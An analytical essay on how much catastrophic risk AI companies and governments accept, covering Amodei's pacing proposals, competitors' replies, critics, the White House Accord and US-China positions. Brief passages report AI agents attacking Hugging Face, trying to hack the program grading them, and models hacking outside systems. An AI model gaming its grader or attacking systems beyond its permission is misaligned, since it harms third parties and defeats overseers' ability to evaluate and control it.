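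By September 2017 the founders were arguing about who would control OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, so he objected to a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. The founders evidently believed that AGI could bring something like a decisive strategic advantage. This belief led them to start another company, out of fear of an American-owned competitor, and before long to distrust each other. Musk left in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023.

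OpenAI's Charter leaves the company to decide which projects share its values. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. Anthropic has at least as good a claim to take safety seriously as any competitor. Altman praised Amodei's proposals that month but did not offer to stop competing with him.

### A limit without a number

None of these documents gives a maximum probability of catastrophe.

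| Document | On competitors | Accident risk the company would accept | What would make it slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Stopping alone would not help | No figure | Being in the lead and seeing a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Some safeguards may depend on what others do | No figure | An internal review that finds the safeguards inadequate |
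| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | May lower safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system | No figure | "Critical" capability without adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Would assist a careful rival close to success | No figure | A careful rival close to success |

xAI came closest to giving a figure in its framework of August 2025. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty forbidden questions and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. But these figures describe behaviour in tests, and nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of disaster.

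Other dangerous industries use numerical limits. American nuclear regulators, for example, aim for less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate that risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there are no comparable data on superintelligences escaping. Announcing a limit would also create a public-relations problem, because a company that set a 1% limit on the risk of human extinction would be saying that it accepted an expected loss of about 80 million lives.

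Company leaders are more willing to estimate the danger than to say how much they would accept. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%. That estimate covers everyone's AI, and Amodei believes that Anthropic makes the total smaller, so it doesn't mean that he accepts a 25% risk from Anthropic's own work. If he is right, the company should exist even if the risk is very high. But a company can use this argument to justify almost any level of danger as long as its competitors look worse.

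### Amodei's case for slowing down

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was playing a growing role in its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He described the agents as sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wanted every developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

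His plan had three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, on a continuing basis. The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety promises, examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Since competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, governments would have to help.
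- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Under the plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it is. The only part of the plan Anthropic committed to was the evaluators.

Amodei was much less relaxed about China. As Bauschard recounts, he argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He thought those projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and could dominate democracies militarily even if nothing went wrong. Anthropic had taken the same position in its statement on the 2025 Paris AI summit, saying that authoritarian countries must not use AI "to establish global military dominance".

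Amodei therefore shares, to some degree, the three beliefs about a rival that raised the break-even risk to 88% in the earlier example. His wish to slow down is consistent with these beliefs because a slowdown shorter than the lead would not lose the race. Even someone willing to accept a very high risk should take such a slowdown, so his call for pacing is not evidence that he has a low appetite for risk. If the American lead disappeared, his argument would not support a slowdown unless China slowed down too.

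Amodei thinks that another year or two at roughly the current level would greatly reduce the risk, but American companies seem to be only about six months ahead. If they delayed superintelligence by a year and China's progress did not change, China would get there six months before them. Such a delay would keep them ahead only if their lead grew, China slowed down too, or Chinese progress depended heavily on American work. This is probably why he combines pacing with strict export controls on chips, although the controls also make Chinese cooperation less likely.

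A deeper inconsistency, according to Bauschard, is that Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats the same AI as an obedient weapon of the state when he discusses China. These views are compatible if a Chinese superintelligence might either escape or obey, and Amodei considers both outcomes terrible. But he would then have two separate reasons for fear, the risk that Chinese AI causes a catastrophe and the loss if China wins safely, and he does not say how much weight he gives each.

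### Why he rejects a halt

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. On safety, he wrote, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

Only the first of these reasons depends on a rival. Betz reports in Fox Business that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze, which suggests that this reason matters most to him and that he mainly objects to halting unilaterally. If he thought the lost benefits alone made a pause undesirable, China's participation would not change his mind.

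The promise to stop is weaker than it sounds because it applies only if safe AI is impossible. Anyone who thought that would put the risk of catastrophe at nearly 100%, and at that level even an actor with an enmity of 0.9 should stop. The difficult cases involve intermediate risks. If Anthropic's evaluators concluded that its next system had a 30% chance of escaping control, but that two more years of work could make it safe, then safe AI would still be possible and the promise would not apply. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he does not say how small they must be before Anthropic goes ahead.

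He says he dislikes the question because people imagine building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, when the chance actually depends on how carefully developers work. That is true, and it is a good reason not to treat anyone's current estimate as fixed, but it isn't a reason to reject a limit on risk. Speed limits make sense even though drivers can choose how fast to go, and a company that can reduce its risk still has to decide when it has reduced it enough.

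The November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. Amodei adds that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both points with approval. The speed limit would go further than anything in the companies' frameworks because it would restrict the process that could turn a small lead into a decisive one.

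### Agreement from competitors

Altman replied on the day the September essay appeared. According to *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed on the need for pacing, said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised that it would also admit independent evaluators. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). That statement covers competition within the United States; for other countries, he asked the government to help with coordination.

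Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) points out that Musk lost nothing by saying this, and that neither he nor Altman had defended the position in public by 17 September, three days after President Trump denounced it. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the same year he launched xAI.

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter in July asking the government to create ways to pace development. OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no laboratory understood alignment well enough to keep scaling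 up at full speed.

If these statements are sincere, the companies are in something like a trust dilemma. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say the same thing, since it gains if its rivals slow down while it keeps going, and in either dilemma a company gives up little by agreeing in public.

### Critics who want more caution

Four days before the September essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports Coxon as saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. This is one person's account of private conversations, but it counts against the theory that the warnings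 are only marketing, because he was giving up his job when he made it.

Mowshowitz objects to the "race to the top", the idea at the centre of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of it, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He admits that this effect is stronger when Anthropic leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that this still means racing to superintelligence, and that Amodei concedes a company can set an example from second place. The case for being first therefore rests on the extra influence of leading, and Amodei gives no estimate of that influence to compare with the danger of going faster.

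The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a harsher statement against Anthropic in November 2026, calling it "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the end of the promise to pause. According to The Next Web, the signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. People with such different views can agree that Anthropic's actions don't match its words but still disagree about which should change.

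Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but thinks all of his proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants governments to require of others. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain anyone. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there and backs them with large fines. An evaluator who works inside Anthropic for a fraction of an employee's pay may start hoping for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at Enron while earning large fees from it.

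This is a serious objection to relying on evaluators alone. But competitors need to know whether others are keeping an agreement, and evaluators could help them find out even without power over the company. The evaluators would have to be able to report what they see, and competitors would also learn something if a company suddenly threw its evaluators out.

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was sceptical even earlier, after Anthropic raised the possibility in June 2026 of a worldwide mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about medium-range nuclear missiles. He told Scientific American, for its article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

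### Critics who want less

On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX" and claimed that only China was happy about the campaign to limit AI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

Companies do sometimes ask for rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves, as Karpf suspects they are doing here. But Trump's remark complicates the view that the warnings are purely commercial. Share prices slipped on the Monday after the essay because a slower expansion of AI would mean fewer orders for chips and data centres. Huang, who sells those chips, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm.

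Critics on this side mostly argue, as Leavy and Thiessen did, that a slowdown would help China. Amodei agrees that a Chinese lead would be dangerous but disagrees about how much room America has to slow down. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, instead attacks him for agitating for a cold war over AI. Amodei had told CBS News that he held a "hawkish position on China". If that position makes Chinese leaders less willing to accept the third step of his plan, it makes the whole plan less safe.

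### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he had ordered the government to adopt for AI that day. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of control:

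- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, both in training and in use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

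The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord is voluntary for now but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely".

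The Accord overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan, but it does not require auditors who check a company's controls to have the same access as an employee. It sets no maximum risk, and the four layers do not require a company to stop work while it fixes a problem. As Gan observed, the Accord also leaves companies free to go as fast as they like. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

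Regular meetings may turn out to be the most useful part, because a company that would slow down if others did needs somewhere to learn whether they would. But rules that apply within each company do little about the competitive pressure between companies, which Amodei had complained about two weeks before.

### What the two governments say

The American government has said much more about losing the AI race than about how much danger it would accept to win. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk America faced from AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, Trump said "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that critics were bringing up things that would not happen.

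Trump's position differs from Aschenbrenner's. A president who sees no danger of losing control of AI doesn't have to weigh that danger against a Chinese victory, so he can favour racing even if he thinks that would be only slightly worse than an American one. Evidence about how bad Chinese dominance would be should not affect his choice much, but a serious accident might.

The government's actions are harder to interpret. According to Parekh, in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. A government that cared only about speed would not do this. But the ban is weak evidence that officials would sacrifice part of America's lead for safety, because the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk.

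Chinese officials talk more about control and less about decisive victory. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control, and it repeated this after Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China also wants to lead the industry. In 2017 it announced that it aimed to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, though this is a much smaller ambition than dominating every rival.

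A government gives up nothing by making public statements about human control, and neither China nor the United States has given a numerical limit on risk. In September the two countries agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. It is far from an agreement to slow down, but it could help each side tell an accident from an attack.

### What the companies have done

By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This went further than most of the agreement in September. But he had also written that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Anthropic was offering to admit evaluators without waiting for other companies, but to slow down together with them. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and the delay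 of the first Claude model supports this claim. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

The company was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu reports that its leaked prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Karpf concludes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay going public. This goes a little too far, because someone who thinks that careful companies must stay in the lead also thinks that they need the money. But shareholders will expect growth, which will make it harder for the company to stop.

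OpenAI postponed its share sale, and Altman said it would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". It is hard to see what OpenAI gave up by waiting, since it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and staying private does not slow research. On the day of the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, it is better evidence of the company's risk appetite than Altman's reply to Amodei, because the executives did not expect the public to see their decision.

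The signing of the Accord also tested how much the companies wanted to slow down. Leaders at four of the six (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google) had endorsed pacing, and each company could have offered to accept a speed limit if the others did. None is known to have done so. They had some excuse, since the president had just called the idea a hoax and an agreement between competitors might have been illegal without his help. An antitrust waiver would remove the legal excuse, so the companies' response to one would help show whether their endorsements were sincere.
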